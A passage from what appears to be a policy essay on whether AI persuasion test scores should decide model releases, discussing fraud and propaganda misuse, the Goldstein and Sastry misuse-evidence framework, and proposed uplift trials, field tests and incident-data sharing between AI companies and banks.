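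The score may also measure the wrong thing. The AI Security Institute found that how much a model helped with fraud depended more on its safeguards than on its capability. Scam centres and propagandists also use AI mainly to translate and to produce content in volume, which models could already do well enough in 2024. A threshold set above today's level of persuasive skill would do nothing about these uses.

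Finally, open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones within months, so withholding a closed model delays misuse rather than preventing it. The value of the delay depends on the kind of misuse. A delay from September to December could stop a model from being used to interfere in a November election, but scammers would start a few months later and carry on indefinitely.

But if every developer reasons this way, none will hold anything back. Both companies let their reviewers consider what competitors have already released. OpenAI sets more explicit conditions for the risks it tracks. It will relax its safeguards only if it says so publicly, judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protects its model better than the competitor does. A threshold for manipulation would need similar conditions, or the least careful developer would set the standard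 for everyone.

The arguments for using a persuasion test in release decisions outweigh the arguments against if a high score only triggers further work, but not if the test alone decides whether a model is released. A developer could reasonably respond to a large jump in persuasive skill by testing its safeguards harder, warning banks and election officials, or delaying the release of the weights. A score of 3.6 or 4.76 is not enough to justify keeping a model from the public.

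### The evidence a release decision needs

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to organise the evidence. They divide the question of whether bad actors will misuse an AI system into three stages:

1. **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful task at all?
2. **Performance:** how well does it do the task, compared with the alternatives?
3. **Observed use:** do people actually use it for that?

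Researchers usually determine whether a misuse is plausible by having experts try to make the model do the task. All three kinds of misuse here are clearly plausible, since models can write scam messages, false claims about voting and propaganda. Showing again that a new model can write a phishing email would therefore add almost nothing to a decision about its release.

Persuasion experiments belong to the second stage, but they cover only part of it. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a bad actor also cares about a tool's cost, reliability and ease of use, and whether it is better than what they already have. They give an example from the debate over biological weapons, where students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the study included no comparison with an ordinary search engine, and later studies that included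 one had less clear results. A finding that a model is more persuasive than a debater has the same weakness if the criminal's alternative is a low-paid worker with a script.

Seeing how people use a system can correct mistaken guesses about who will misuse it and how. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Similarly, people who feared highly persuasive AI might not have guessed how much scam centres would value it for translation.

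Because a new model has no record of use before its release, a developer could examine the accounts it banned for misusing the previous model, work out what was holding those users back, and test whether the new model removes that obstacle. If scammers kept paying people to talk to victims because AI conversations cost too much, the new model's price might matter more than its score in a debate. If they abandoned long conversations because the model forgot what the victim had said, better memory would matter more. This approach would be a much better guide to the danger than a general persuasion score, although it would miss anyone the developer had not caught.

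### The missing studies

Nobody has run a good uplift trial for fraud or propaganda. For biology, Google DeepMind drew on a randomised trial that compared novices doing laboratory work with AI to novices who had only the internet. A comparable trial for scams could hire experienced salespeople or call-centre workers and randomly assign some to use an AI model and the rest to use scripts and ordinary translation software. Both groups would try to win the trust of volunteers and get them to do something harmless. Researchers would count successes per hour and per dollar, which is closer to what a syndicate cares about than successes per conversation.

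Such a trial would need many more people than the 22 who completed the week-long trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a rise in compliance from 18% to 28% would take about 270 volunteers in each group, and more if each worker handled several volunteers.

Field tests of reach would show how many people respond when nobody has paid them to. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI letters only slightly less often. Researchers could do a similar test with a charity or an openly run campaign by randomly assigning people on its contact list to hear from a human or an AI. For phishing, they could add AI-written messages to the fake emails that many companies already send to train their staff. Giving a real propaganda agency a better model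 would be unethical, so these tests would have to use legitimate organisations as stand-ins.

Most of the evidence on persuasion covers only text. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next, as well as models that can take actions. On a phone call, an AI loses its advantage in speed but could gain another if it can sound like the victim's daughter. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to consent to a fake emergency call sometime in the next few months, then randomly varying whether the caller has a familiar cloned voice or a stranger's. The delay would give volunteers time to stop expecting the call, but the researchers would need to end the call quickly and explain what had happened.

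The last gap is in the incident data, because no single company can see the whole crime. An AI company can see what a scammer asked its model to write, a messaging platform can see who received the message, and a bank can see whether anyone paid. This is why OpenAI could not tell whether the Cambodian romance scammers it banned had been paid.

If AI companies gave banks the account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses they found in such chats, banks could look for payments to them. Platforms could report how many people the same scammers had contacted. These data would give the first direct estimates of how many targets paid and how much they lost. Comparing similar scams with and without AI would then help estimate how much of the loss the model had caused. Goldstein and Sastry warn that closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy, so companies would need to share data only from accounts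 they had already investigated.
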